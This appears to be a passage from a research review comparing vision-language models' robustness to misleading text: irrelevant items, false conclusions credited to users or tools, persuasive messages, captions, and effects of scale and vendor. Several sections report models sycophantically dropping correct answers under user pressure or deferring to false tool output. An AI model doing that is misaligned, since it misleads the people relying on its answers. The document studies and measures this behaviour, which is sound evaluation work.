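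The tests covered five general-purpose VLMs, with thinking turned off, and eight "decision models". A decision model returns a choice from a fixed list with a probability for each option, and writes no text. Seven of the eight are built from those five VLMs.

For irrelevant text, Li and colleagues added one, two or four items from other questions in the same dataset, such as the description of a different robot's task. All thirteen models lost accuracy at every count, but the average loss fell from 3.7 points with one item to 2.9 with two and 2.6 with four. The share of changed answers was 11.6%, 10.8% and 11.1%, respectively. That share rose from 12.9% to 15.2% for LFM2.5-VL-3B and fell from 9.2% to 7.4% for the decision model JEV-27B-VL. One possible reason that more items did not consistently do more harm is that a single extra item looks like part of the task, while four unrelated ones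 are easier to recognize as background.

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) describes the effect on a model's probabilities. It measures the decision margin, the log-probability of one answer minus that of a rival. If $m_o$ is the margin without the irrelevant text and $m_c$ the margin with it, then across several models and benchmarks

$$m_c \approx a\,m_o + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for a given model and benchmark. The text therefore stretches or shrinks the margins and shifts them all by a similar amount. The answer changes only if the margin changes sign, which is most likely when the two answers were nearly tied. This could explain why irrelevant text changes some answers and leaves most alone, although the formula does not explain why $a$ and $b$ take the values they do.

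### A conclusion from a user, a system or a tool

Li and colleagues also tested whether the named source of a wrong answer matters. They added a one-line conclusion before the answer options and attributed it to a previous system, a tentative user, a confident user or a software tool. The tentative user's line, for example, was "User opinion: I think the answer is No." They tested each source once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, using the same wording for every question.

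For each group of models, the table shows the average error introduction rate (EIR) under wrong conclusions and the average error correction rate (ECR). ECR is the share of originally wrong answers that became right under a correct conclusion.

| Source of the conclusion | Decision models: EIR | ECR | General-purpose models: EIR | ECR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13.4% | 34.0% | 23.1% | 37.9% |
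| User, tentative | 17.2% | 40.9% | 44.6% | 69.5% |
| User, strongly worded | 20.9% | 44.2% | 48.9% | 71.9% |
| Tool | 29.1% | 59.2% | 56.5% | 81.0% |

A wrong conclusion from a tool did more than twice as much damage as the same conclusion from a previous system. Ten of the thirteen models made the most new errors with the tool. The exceptions include Clef, a decision model that made new errors more often with a confident user (27%) than with a tool (22%). Gemma 4 12B had one of the largest gaps in the other direction, with an EIR of 30% for a tentative user and 58% for a tool.

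Sycophancy doesn't explain these differences well, since a tool has no feelings to please and still had more influence than a user. Deference to a source that sounds reliable is a better explanation. However, Li and colleagues used only one phrasing per source, so the phrasing could account for part of the difference.

The correction rates rise in the same order as the error rates. Qwen3.5-4B corrected 92% of its original errors when the tool was right and lost 77% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong. For the decision model d1-3B, the figures were 28% and 10%. Whether such deference is a fault depends on how often the tool is right. Let $q$ be that share and $A_0$ the model's accuracy without the conclusion. If correct conclusions never spoil a correct answer and wrong ones never fix a wrong answer by luck, the change in accuracy is

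$$q\,(1-A_0)\cdot\text{ECR} \;-\; (1-q)\,A_0\cdot\text{EIR}$$

The general-purpose models started at an average accuracy of 72.6%. At their average rates for a tool, a tool would raise their accuracy if it were right more than about 65% of the time, and would raise it by roughly 16 points if it were right 90% of the time. The models had no information about the tool's record, so the EIR shows how exposed they are to a bad tool but does not show that they trust tools too much.

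A short false description of the image, with no named source, had an average EIR of 18.8% for the decision models and 33.4% for the general-purpose ones. The harm varied greatly between tasks. The decision models changed 43% of their initially correct answers to match the false description when looking for defects in manufactured products, but only 8% when identifying document types. The models may have relied more on the text where the image was harder to read, since a scratch on a metal part is harder to verify than the layout of a letter.

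### Arguments, credentials, feelings and insistence

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false claim does more harm when it comes with an argument. To build their benchmark, ConText-VQA, they began with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven models in the study answered correctly. Every model therefore starts at 100% accuracy, and any loss equals the EIR.

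For each question, they picked the wrong option that the models had found most plausible on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages in favour of it in four styles. In one example, the photograph shows a bird in flight and the messages claim that it is sitting:

- **Repetition** insists that the answer is "sitting" and that this is undeniable.
- **Logical appeals** argue from invented visual details, such as folded wings and a lack of motion blur.
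- **Credibility appeals** present similar details as the judgment of an expert in image processing.
- **Emotional appeals** describe the bird's supposed rest as calm and tranquil.

Every message also states outright that the false option is the answer and that the correct option is not. The table shows percentage accuracy after one message, with thinking turned off, for seven of the eleven models.

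| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.0 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
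| *Mean of all eleven* | *50.9* | *43.5* | *51.3* | *61.5* |

Mean accuracy over all styles was 51.7%, so one message overturned almost half of the correct answers. On average, logical appeals lowered accuracy the most and emotional appeals the least.

The averages combine two opposite patterns. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted most of the detailed messages but were misled much more often by simple repetition. For the other nine models, logical appeals were far more damaging, with mean accuracy of 34% compared with 52% under repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted repetition better than any other style, and GPT-4o mini failed about equally under all of them, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that repetition mainly sways proprietary models does not hold for all four that they tested.

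Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong training to follow instructions makes some models yield to insistence. Another possibility is that a capable model can check an argument about folded wings against the photograph, but can't check "this is undeniable." Lai and Huang's results fit this second explanation, since five of their six models were more accurate with a detailed false description than with a vague one.

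Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are harder to interpret because it also wrote the messages. It had the highest average accuracy of the eleven models, 84.6%, and its advantage was greatest against the three message styles in which it had invented visual details. A model may be less easily misled by text it wrote itself, or Gemini may be better at interpreting images. Zhang and colleagues did not have a second model write the messages, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations.

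The effect also varied by kind of question. Messages overturned 78% of answers that required reasoning or outside knowledge, compared with 48% for object recognition and 47% for attributes such as colour. The published rates average 56% when weighted by the number of questions of each kind, but the reported overall rate is 48%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Repeating the persuasion

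Zhang and colleagues continued each conversation for up to four rounds. In every round, they sent a new message in the same style, but only for questions that the model still answered correctly. Mean accuracy was 51.7% after the first round, 43.9% after the second, 41.7% after the third and 40.5% after the fourth. It fell 48 points after the first message and another 11 over the next three.

Two variants, run with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o, were designed to separate the effect of persuasion from that of conversation length. In one, every message was a neutral paragraph of the same length. In the other, only the first message was persuasive and the later ones were neutral.

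| Model and messages | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all neutral | 97.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, persuasive once | 64.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, persuasive every round | 64.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o, all neutral | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o, persuasive once | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, persuasive every round | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Making the conversation longer did little harm by itself. By the fourth round, repeated messages had lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 5 points more than a single message had, and GPT-4o's by 2 points more. The decline slows partly because of the test's design, since the questions on which a model is most easily misled drop out in the first round. The model's earlier correct replies also stay in the conversation and may help keep its answers consistent.

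Repetition narrowed the differences between styles. Over four rounds, mean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 44.4% under emotional appeals and from 43.5% to 36.3% under logical ones, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 8. Testing a style with one message can therefore understate how much it lowers accuracy in a longer conversation.

Persuasion can also lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. Zhang and colleagues report that InternVL3-8B gave the correct option a probability above 99% on 84.9% of questions before any message, and on 38.8% after four rounds.

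### Accurate text can also mislead

Some systems ask a VLM to describe an image, then give it the description as extra evidence. *GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) found that this can lower accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions and other images that tend to fool VLMs. Adding the model's own caption to the prompt reduced accuracy from 61.2% to 51.3% for a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned to reason before answering, and from 66.7% to 59.9% for InternVL3-8B.

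To find out why, they wrote two questions for each image in a set of everyday photographs. One was a "global" question about the scene as a whole, such as its layout or main objects, and the other was a "detail" question about an object that takes up less than 5% of the picture. Since both questions share an image and a caption, any difference in the caption's effect must come from the question. The table shows the fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy with each of several added texts of equal length.

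| Added text | Global questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Neutral filler | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Caption of another image | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Own caption with the words shuffled | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Own caption | 67.4% | 58.4% |

The model's own caption raised accuracy by 4 points on global questions but lowered it by 10 on detail questions. The other texts lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, so the caption's content, rather than its length, caused the drop. With the caption, all four models in the study did better on global questions and worse on detail questions. Among detail questions that a model had answered correctly from the image alone, Li and Zhang found that adding the caption made 14% to 21% of the answers wrong.

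Accuracy depends more on whether the caption mentions what the question asks about than on the type of question. When the caption mentioned it, accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points on both global and detail questions. When it did not, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on global questions and by 10 to 15 on detail questions. Accuracy falls most on detail questions because captions tend to leave out small objects. If the photograph of the purple carrot also showed a small label, a caption about the carrot and the board could make the model worse at reading the label, even if the caption were entirely true.

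Li and Zhang trace the loss to attention, which determines how much weight a model gives each part of its input. With a caption present, the image's share of attention in InternVL2-8B fell from 62% to 47%. Shifting attention back towards the image restored much of the lost accuracy on detail questions. Their remedy compares the model's answers with and without the caption, and gives the caption less weight when the model was already confident. It raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's score on HallusionBench to 64.8%, above the model's score with no caption.

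This explanation is limited because the study checked whether a caption mentions an object, but not whether it describes the object correctly. Some of the loss on HallusionBench could therefore come from false captions.

MM-SystemOneBias avoids that uncertainty because Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check that each accurate description matched the image. These descriptions raised the average accuracy of the general-purpose models by 10 points but lowered that of the decision models by 3. Five of the eight decision models lost accuracy, including TypeSafe Jev, which lost 19 points. In these five, the added text changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

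### Comparing the kinds of text

The best-supported cause of lost accuracy is the misleading text's relevance to the question. False text that answers the question lowers most models' accuracy much more than unrelated text does, and both Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues rule out length as the reason. The brand test is the main exception, but its "irrelevant" condition also removed text that named the right answer.

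The evidence on authority is good for fixed-choice tasks, because Li and colleagues changed the source while keeping the question and the wrong answer the same. Argument also affects accuracy, but the direction of its effect differs between models, so no style of persuasion is the most damaging for all of them. Insistent repetition within a single message was the most effective style against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When misleading messages continued over several rounds, the later ones added much less harm than the first.

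These effects cannot be ranked by size because the studies tested them differently. Qwen2-VL-7B kept 59% of its accuracy with false descriptions of photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 43% under logical appeals, but these figures do not establish that arguments do more harm than descriptions. Deng and colleagues warned the models about the text, while Zhang and colleagues did not in their main test. Zhang and colleagues also used only questions that every model could answer and targeted the most tempting wrong option. The averages from MM-SystemOneBias come from different tasks, and its decision models may not behave like a chatbot.

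The choice of writer also complicates the comparison. In Deng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o both wrote the false descriptions and was one of the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both roles in Zhang and colleagues' study. In Lai and Huang's experiment, switching writers changed GPT-5.1's accuracy by 60 points. The gap between any two styles of persuasion in ConText-VQA was smaller than that for ten of the eleven models. The exception was GPT-4o, whose accuracy was 61 points higher under emotional appeals than under repetition.

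## Does a larger model of the same family resist misleading text better?

In most of the open-weight families that researchers have tested at several sizes, the larger model keeps more of its accuracy when the prompt contains false text. The improvement ranges from about one percentage point to more than 30, and it depends heavily on the kind of text. In some comparisons the larger model is less resistant, including most of those in a 2024 study of user opinions.

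### LLaVA-NeXT at 7B, 13B and 34B

In March 2025, Deng and colleagues published results for three sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-weight family from 2024 that newer models have replaced. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without a false description, along with normalized accuracy and the text preference ratio (TPR).

| Dataset | Size | No added text | False description | Normalized accuracy | TPR |
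|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 36.1 | 85.5 |
| | 13B | 81.0 | 37.6 | 46.4 | 74.4 |
| | 34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 51.7 | 67.6 |
| DocVQA | 7B | 53.6 | 10.0 | 18.7 | 87.8 |
| | 13B | 57.7 | 11.0 | 19.1 | 86.8 |
| | 34B | 64.0 | 15.1 | 23.6 | 82.7 |
| MathVista | 7B | 35.8 | 19.7 | 55.0 | 84.2 |
| | 13B | 36.2 | 20.6 | 56.9 | 80.8 |
| | 34B | 34.0 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 67.6 |

On everyday photographs (VQAv2), every measure improves with model size. However, the 34B model still lost 40 points when given a short false description, and in the conflicts where it followed either the image or the text, it followed the text two-thirds of the time.

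Deng and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger language model "saturates". Their VQAv2 results fit this conclusion, since accuracy with false text rose by 9 points from 7B to 13B but by only 5 points from 13B to 34B, a much bigger increase in size. On the other datasets, the improvement was larger from 13B to 34B than from 7B to 13B. Accuracy on DocVQA rose by 1 point in the first step and 4 points in the second, while TPR on MathVista fell by 3 points and then by 13 points.

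The MathVista results also show how normalized accuracy can overstate a larger model's robustness. Normalized accuracy rose by 7 points between 13B and 34B, but accuracy with false text rose by only 1 point, which is within sampling error for 1,000 questions. More than half of the apparent improvement comes from the 34B model's lower accuracy without any text.

A model could resist false text either by telling it apart from true text or by relying less on all text. On VQAv2, the 7B model followed accurate descriptions (86.3%) about as often as false ones (85.5%). The 13B model followed accurate ones just as often but false ones 12 points less, so it was somewhat better at telling them apart. At 34B, both rates were about 7 points lower than at 13B and the gap was the same, so the increase from 13B to 34B reduced reliance on text in general.

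The brand-detection results, which come from web pages with an invented brand name in the text, are too inconsistent to show a trend. Deng and colleagues report two sets of figures for the 7B and 13B models.

| Size | Screenshot alone | False brand, main results | Normalized | False brand, full results | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 78.6 | 55.3 | 70.4 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
| 13B | 83.0 | 60.0 | 72.3 | 34.0 | 40.9 |
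| 34B | 66.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 | 53.5 | 80.8 |

In the main results, the 34B model has the highest normalized accuracy but the lowest actual accuracy, because it recognises far fewer brands from the screenshot alone. In the full results, the 13B model performs very poorly and the 34B model is barely ahead of the 7B in normalized accuracy. Both sets are arithmetically consistent, so it is impossible to tell from the numbers which is correct.

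Size made a much larger difference when a Wikipedia passage replaced the page's text. Accuracy was 16.3% for the 7B model, 11.7% for the 13B and 52.8% for the 34B. The smaller models often answered with a name from the passage, while the 34B model rarely did. These figures appear only in the full results, so they deserve some caution too.

### Qwen2.5-VL at 7B, 32B and 72B

V-FAT covers a wider range of sizes within one family. Level 1 pairs atypical images with neutral questions, level 2 pairs ordinary images with false premises, and level 3 pairs atypical images with false premises. The table gives percentage accuracy from Wang and colleagues, and its last row compares the 7B and 72B results.

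| Size | Multiple choice: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Open-ended: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 79.1 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 40.4 | 58.6 |
| 32B | 80.1 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 58.9 |
| 72B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| *Gain, 7B to 72B* | *1.3* | *11.3* | *8.6* | *5.6* | *15.6* | *4.6* |

Wang and colleagues conclude that resistance to false premises does not improve in proportion to scale, and that following such cues "cannot be mitigated by scaling alone". They base this on the visual robustness score (VRS), which combines accuracy with avoidance of the suggested wrong answer. The 72B model's VRS fell from 0.816 at level 1 to 0.780 at level 2.

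That comparison understates the benefit of scale. The 7B model's VRS at level 2 was only 0.639, and in both formats accuracy rose more with model size at level 2 than at any other level. In multiple choice, the 72B model made 44% fewer errors than the 7B model at level 2 and 6% fewer at level 1. Comparing level 2 with level 1 is also an imperfect test of resistance because the levels use different kinds of image.

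The claim that scaling alone is not enough still holds for open-ended questions. The 72B model got 44% of the level 2 questions wrong, even though the images were ordinary. Its accuracy was 17.6 points lower on level 2 than on level 1, a large gap, though smaller than the 7B model's 27.5 points. Level 2 questions ask the model to explain a scene under a false premise, so some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to contradict the user.

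In Wang and colleagues' results, accuracy averaged over the two formats rose from 65.7% at 7B to 73.5% at 72B, or 7.8 points. Average VRS rose from 0.71 to 0.79, or 8 points on the same scale. These averages do not support their claim that VRS rises more slowly with size than accuracy does.

A tenfold increase in size appears to help the model least against language priors. The gains at level 1 were 1.3 points in multiple choice and 5.6 points in the open-ended format. These amount to 4 and 17 questions if the accuracies cover 302 items, as the arithmetic suggests, and both could be due to chance. The gains at level 2 in both formats, and at level 3 in multiple choice, are larger than sampling error can easily explain. The evidence that scale helps is therefore much clearer for rejecting false claims in the prompt than for overcoming the model's own expectations.

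When a false premise was added to an atypical image, the larger models resisted it better in multiple choice but not in open-ended answers. In multiple choice, the premise lowered the 7B model's score by 5.3 points and the 32B model's by 1.7, but raised the 72B model's by 2.0. In open-ended answers, it lowered their scores by 9.3, 11.6 and 10.3 points respectively. One possible reason is that a larger model makes better use of the correct answer when it appears among the options, which would not help when the model has to produce the answer itself.

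These results also do not suggest that gains stop at larger sizes. On open-ended level 2 questions, accuracy rose by 5 points from 7B to 32B and by 10 points from 32B to 72B.

### Small models and persuasive messages

Zhang and colleagues tested three families with models below 10B on ConText-VQA, where every model starts at 100% accuracy. The table shows mean percentage accuracy across the four styles of message, after one round and after four, followed by accuracy after one message in each style.

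| Model | Mean, one round | Mean, four rounds | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.3 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 56.6 | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| InternVL3-1B | 42.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 47.1 |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.3 | 44.0 | 71.5 | 44.9 | 55.9 | 72.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.7 | 50.1 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 |
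| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 49.6 | 35.3 | 31.6 | 49.6 | 52.5 | 64.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.1 | 36.4 | 75.0 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 63.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling up helps. Mean accuracy rises with size in every family, but by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-VL gained 34 points between 3B and 7B, while InternVL3 gained 19 points between 1B and 2B and only 3 more by 8B.

Larger models improved most against insistent messages, which rely on plain repetition. Between the smallest and largest sizes, accuracy under these messages rose by 61 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 37 for InternVL3 and 43 for LLaVA-OneVision. Under logical appeals, InternVL3 gained only 7 points, nearly all of them by the 2B size, and LLaVA-OneVision lost 6. The largest models in the three families had similar accuracy under these appeals, between 42.6% and 45.4%. Only the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL was far below that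 range.

LLaVA-OneVision's overall gain comes almost entirely from resisting repetition better. Its 7B model did about as well as its 0.5B model against credibility and emotional appeals, and worse against logical ones. The larger model may be easier to mislead with an argument about folded wings or missing motion blur because it follows the argument better, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

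Over four rounds of messages, LLaVA-OneVision's advantage at 7B shrank from 10 points to 1, because the larger model lost many more answers in the later rounds. For InternVL3, however, the advantage of 8B over 2B grew from 3 points to 6. A test with a single message can therefore overstate or understate how much size helps in a longer argument.

General ability does not explain the biggest difference, the 34-point gap between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the 7B model after one persuasive message. The two models had almost the same ordinary accuracy, scoring 86.7% and 88.3% on the 2,000 questions from which Zhang and colleagues chose the test set, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the gap.

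### Qwen3.5 and a later generation

The most recent size series, from November 2026, has two models from the same generation and one from a later generation. Li and colleagues measured the error introduction rate (EIR), for which lower is better. The table gives the EIR in per cent for false conclusions from each of four sources, the mean of those four, and the EIR for false descriptions. It also includes a 3B model from another developer, Liquid AI, for comparison.

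| Model | Accuracy without text | Previous system | User, tentative | User, strongly worded | Tool | Mean of the four | False description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.7 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 61.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.4 | 22.2 | 53.3 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 47.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.5 | 25.3 | 48.6 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 47.1 | 29.3 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 73.7 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 31.0 |

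Within Qwen3.5, the 9B model made fewer new errors than the 4B model in every column, by 7 to 19 points. Qwen3.8-27B has three times as many parameters as the 9B model but made about as many new errors on average. It made slightly fewer with misleading text from users and slightly more with text from tools and previous systems. Because it belongs to a later generation, we cannot tell whether the extra parameters stopped helping or a change in training cancelled their effect.

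The larger Qwen3.5 model also accepted correct conclusions less often. Averaged over the four sources, the 4B model fixed 79% of its original errors when the conclusion was right, and the 9B model fixed 69%. Moving to the larger model reduced the harm from wrong conclusions by 14 points and the benefit from correct ones by 9. The larger model's apparently better use of the image may partly reflect a lower tendency to change its answers.

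LFM2.5-VL-3B has the fewest parameters in the table and by far the lowest EIR for false conclusions. It also benefits least from correct conclusions, which fix 53% of its errors. Its advantage disappears with false descriptions, where its EIR is close to that of Qwen3.5-9B.

The specialised decision models in the same benchmark, which choose from a fixed list without writing text, do not follow the pattern within Qwen3.5. For false conclusions, the smaller d3-mini, which uses Qwen3.5-4B, had an EIR of 10.0%, compared with 15.2% for d3, which uses Qwen3.8-27B. The smaller Clef-Flash also had a lower EIR than Clef (17.0% compared with 19.3%). For false descriptions, Clef-Flash was slightly better than Clef, but d3 had a lower EIR than d3-mini (17.7% compared with 23.7%). The models in each pair also differ in generation, so these results do not show that smaller decision models are inherently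 safer.

### When the larger model gave in more often

The clearest contrary evidence comes from an older benchmark, MM-SY. In *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from each of ten categories, such as colour, counting and sport. A model first chose from four options. A simulated user then asked it, in a suggestive, politely critical or strong tone, to switch to a particular wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model abandoned its correct answer.

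| Model | Suggestive | Polite | Strong | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-1.5, 2B | 75.6% | 66.8% | 98.1% | 80.2% |
| InternVL-1.5, 26B | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer2, 1.8B | 33.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% | 28.8% |
| InternLM-XComposer2, 7B | 41.9% | 29.7% | 47.9% | 39.8% |

Sycophancy increased with size in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 23 points. The exception was InternVL-1.5 under the strong tone, where the 2B model had almost no correct answers left. Li, Ji and colleagues state that the two models in each pair were trained on the same data, which removes a common problem with comparing sizes.

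One likely reason for the different results is that MM-SY's user asks the model outright to switch to a particular wrong answer. A model that follows instructions more reliably may comply more often. ConText-VQA also pushes a particular wrong answer after the model has responded, but its messages assert or argue that the answer is right, and larger models did better on average. ConText-VQA's models are also at least a generation newer, and developers may have trained them differently. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

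MM-SY rules out a simple law that more parameters make a VLM more resistant to users. Its results also show that model family matters. InternVL-1.5 at 2B gave in almost three times as often as InternLM-XComposer2 at 1.8B, and that 51-point gap is about five times the average difference between sizes within either family.

### Larger models that do worse without misleading text

Inverse scaling is when larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases of it on ordinary benchmarks, but none involves misleading text in the sense used here. The only wrong text was in the answer options of multiple-choice questions, and those options are not presented as facts about the image.

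Larger models were ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons, so the 375 cases are exceptions. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller one had a clear lead in 9 of 666 comparisons. Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance, since only 133 would pass a conventional significance test, even without correcting for the thousands of comparisons in the search.

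In other cases, the larger model scores much lower, and the gap is hard to dismiss. On jigsaw questions, where a model must pick the piece that completes a picture, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 84% correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B only 62%. Both are dense models, so the number of active parameters does not explain the gap. On questions about particle motion and energy, Gemma 3 scored 95.1% at 12B and 51.2% at 27B. Three of the authors checked a sample of 127 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not, and judged 84.3% to be real errors by the larger model.

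A tester could mistake these visual failures for weak resistance to misleading text. If the tester added false text to the jigsaw questions and reported only final accuracy, the 32B model could appear much less robust than the 4B model even if the text had changed no answers.

The prompt can also affect which size does better. When Saxena and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model's median lead fell from 8 questions to none, and 96 of the 375 cases still met the study's threshold. Part of the change came from smaller models, which got worse in 251 cases.

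Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger models may be more easily drawn to plausible wrong options on questions that require specialist knowledge. They also cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find text-only tasks on which larger language models do worse. In 2023 its organisers identified strong priors as one cause. On V-FAT's level 1 questions, however, where images conflict with priors, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy stayed almost level or rose slightly with size, so larger models in that family relied on their priors about as much as smaller ones, or slightly less.

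### What else changes with size

Starting accuracy affects even scores that account for it, such as EIR. EIR is measured only on the questions each model originally answered correctly, and a larger model's correct answers usually include harder questions. Suppose a small model answers 70 easy questions correctly, and a large one answers the same 70 plus 20 harder ones. If false text overturns 20% of the easy answers for both models and 60% of the large model's hard answers, EIR is 14/70 (20%) for the small model and 26/90 (29%) for the large one. The large model appears less robust, although it does at least as well on both groups of questions.

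This effect works against the larger model, so it cannot explain why Qwen3.5-9B had both higher starting accuracy and a lower EIR than the 4B model. ConText-VQA avoids the problem by testing every model on the same 920 questions, but even a 0.5B model can answer these, so the results may not apply to harder questions. Some of the small models' correct answers were also presumably lucky guesses among the options, and a persuasive message would easily overturn those.

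**Quantization** means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory at some risk to accuracy. A 72B model needs about 144 gigabytes for its parameters at 16 bits each, and about 36 gigabytes at 4 bits. A tester with limited hardware might quantize only the largest model in a family, and any damage would look like an effect of size. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran all their open-weight models at 16 bits, so quantization cannot explain the differences between sizes in ConText-VQA or MM-SystemOneBias. Wang and colleagues say only that they used default configurations. None of these results shows how quantization affects resistance to misleading text.

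A model's generation can matter as much as a large increase in size. In V-FAT, Qwen3-VL-8B had the same average VRS (0.75) as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with a quarter of the parameters. Plotting the two models on one curve would make size seem to have no effect.

A model's family can matter more than its size. When given false descriptions on VQAv2, Qwen2-VL-7B kept 59% of its accuracy, while LLaVA-NeXT-34B kept 52%. On V-FAT's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 75.7% and InternVL3-78B averaged 68.1%. Studies that test only one model per family are therefore weak evidence about size. *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2024) tested leading questions on five models from five families and found that their error patterns varied greatly, but differences in design and training could explain that variation even if size had no effect.

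Comparing models within one family reduces these problems but does not remove them. Saxena and colleagues point out that models with the same family name can still differ in their language model, vision encoder, training data, and the later training that shapes how they respond to users. This later training may be especially important here. JEV-27B-VL, Clef and d3 are all decision models based on Qwen3.8-27B, yet their EIRs for false conclusions were 33.4%, 19.3% and 15.2%. This 18.2-point spread among models of the same size is larger than the 14-point gain from Qwen3.5-4B to 9B.

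The size series therefore compare models as developers released them and do not isolate the effect of adding parameters. For a cleaner experiment, Saxena and colleagues propose training VLMs of several sizes with one fully published recipe. To measure resistance to misleading text, the experiment would also need to test each model on the same questions with and without that text.

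## Are proprietary models more robust than open-weight ones?

Companies' most capable proprietary models usually resist misleading text better than the open-weight models in the same study, but their cheaper models often do not. In one test, two of these cheaper models did worse than an open-weight model with one billion parameters.

### The flagships' lead on false descriptions

Deng and colleagues tested four proprietary and six open-weight models and concluded that the open-weight models have stronger text bias. The table shows normalized accuracy with false text, rounded to the nearest per cent. The last two rows give the best and worst open-weight results on each dataset.

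| Model | VQAv2 | DocVQA | MathVista | Brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 102 | 97 | 88 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 87 | 70 | 101 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 55 | 46 | 95 |
| Claude Haiku | 51 | 58 | 48 | 93 |
| *Best open-weight* | *65* | *65* | *73* | *96* |
| *Worst open-weight* | *36* | *19* | *52* | *47* |

Claude Sonnet kept more of its accuracy than every open-weight model on all four datasets, and GPT-4o did so on three. On MathVista, Molmo-7B-D kept slightly more than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o still answered more questions correctly with the false text present (41.2% against 32.9%). GPT-4o also wrote the false descriptions for the first three datasets, but that can't explain the proprietary models' lead, because Claude Sonnet, which didn't write them, did even better.

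The two smaller proprietary models had no such lead. Claude Haiku kept a smaller share of its accuracy on VQAv2 than three of the open-weight models, and on MathVista both small proprietary models kept a smaller share than all six. Lucky guesses inflate normalized accuracy for weak models on MathVista, so the MathVista result is weaker evidence against the small proprietary models than it looks. In unnormalized accuracy with false text, GPT-4o mini was in the middle of the open-weight group.

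The open-weight models in the comparison are also fairly small. Four of the six have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 34 billion. Some of the flagships' advantage could therefore come from their size.

### False captions on scientific figures

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, August 2026) tests eight models, including much larger open-weight ones, on 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts collected from research papers. Two of the eight are proprietary flagships, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

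For 100 of the charts, GPT-4o rewrote the caption so that about 70% of it stayed true and the rest made two or three false claims. These concerned secondary details, such as a minor trend or a value that was off by 20 to 40%. Each model then described the chart with the altered caption in its prompt. For each false claim, GPT-4o judged whether the description agreed with the caption or with the chart. The resistance score is the share of false claims on which the description followed the chart, excluding claims it did not mention.

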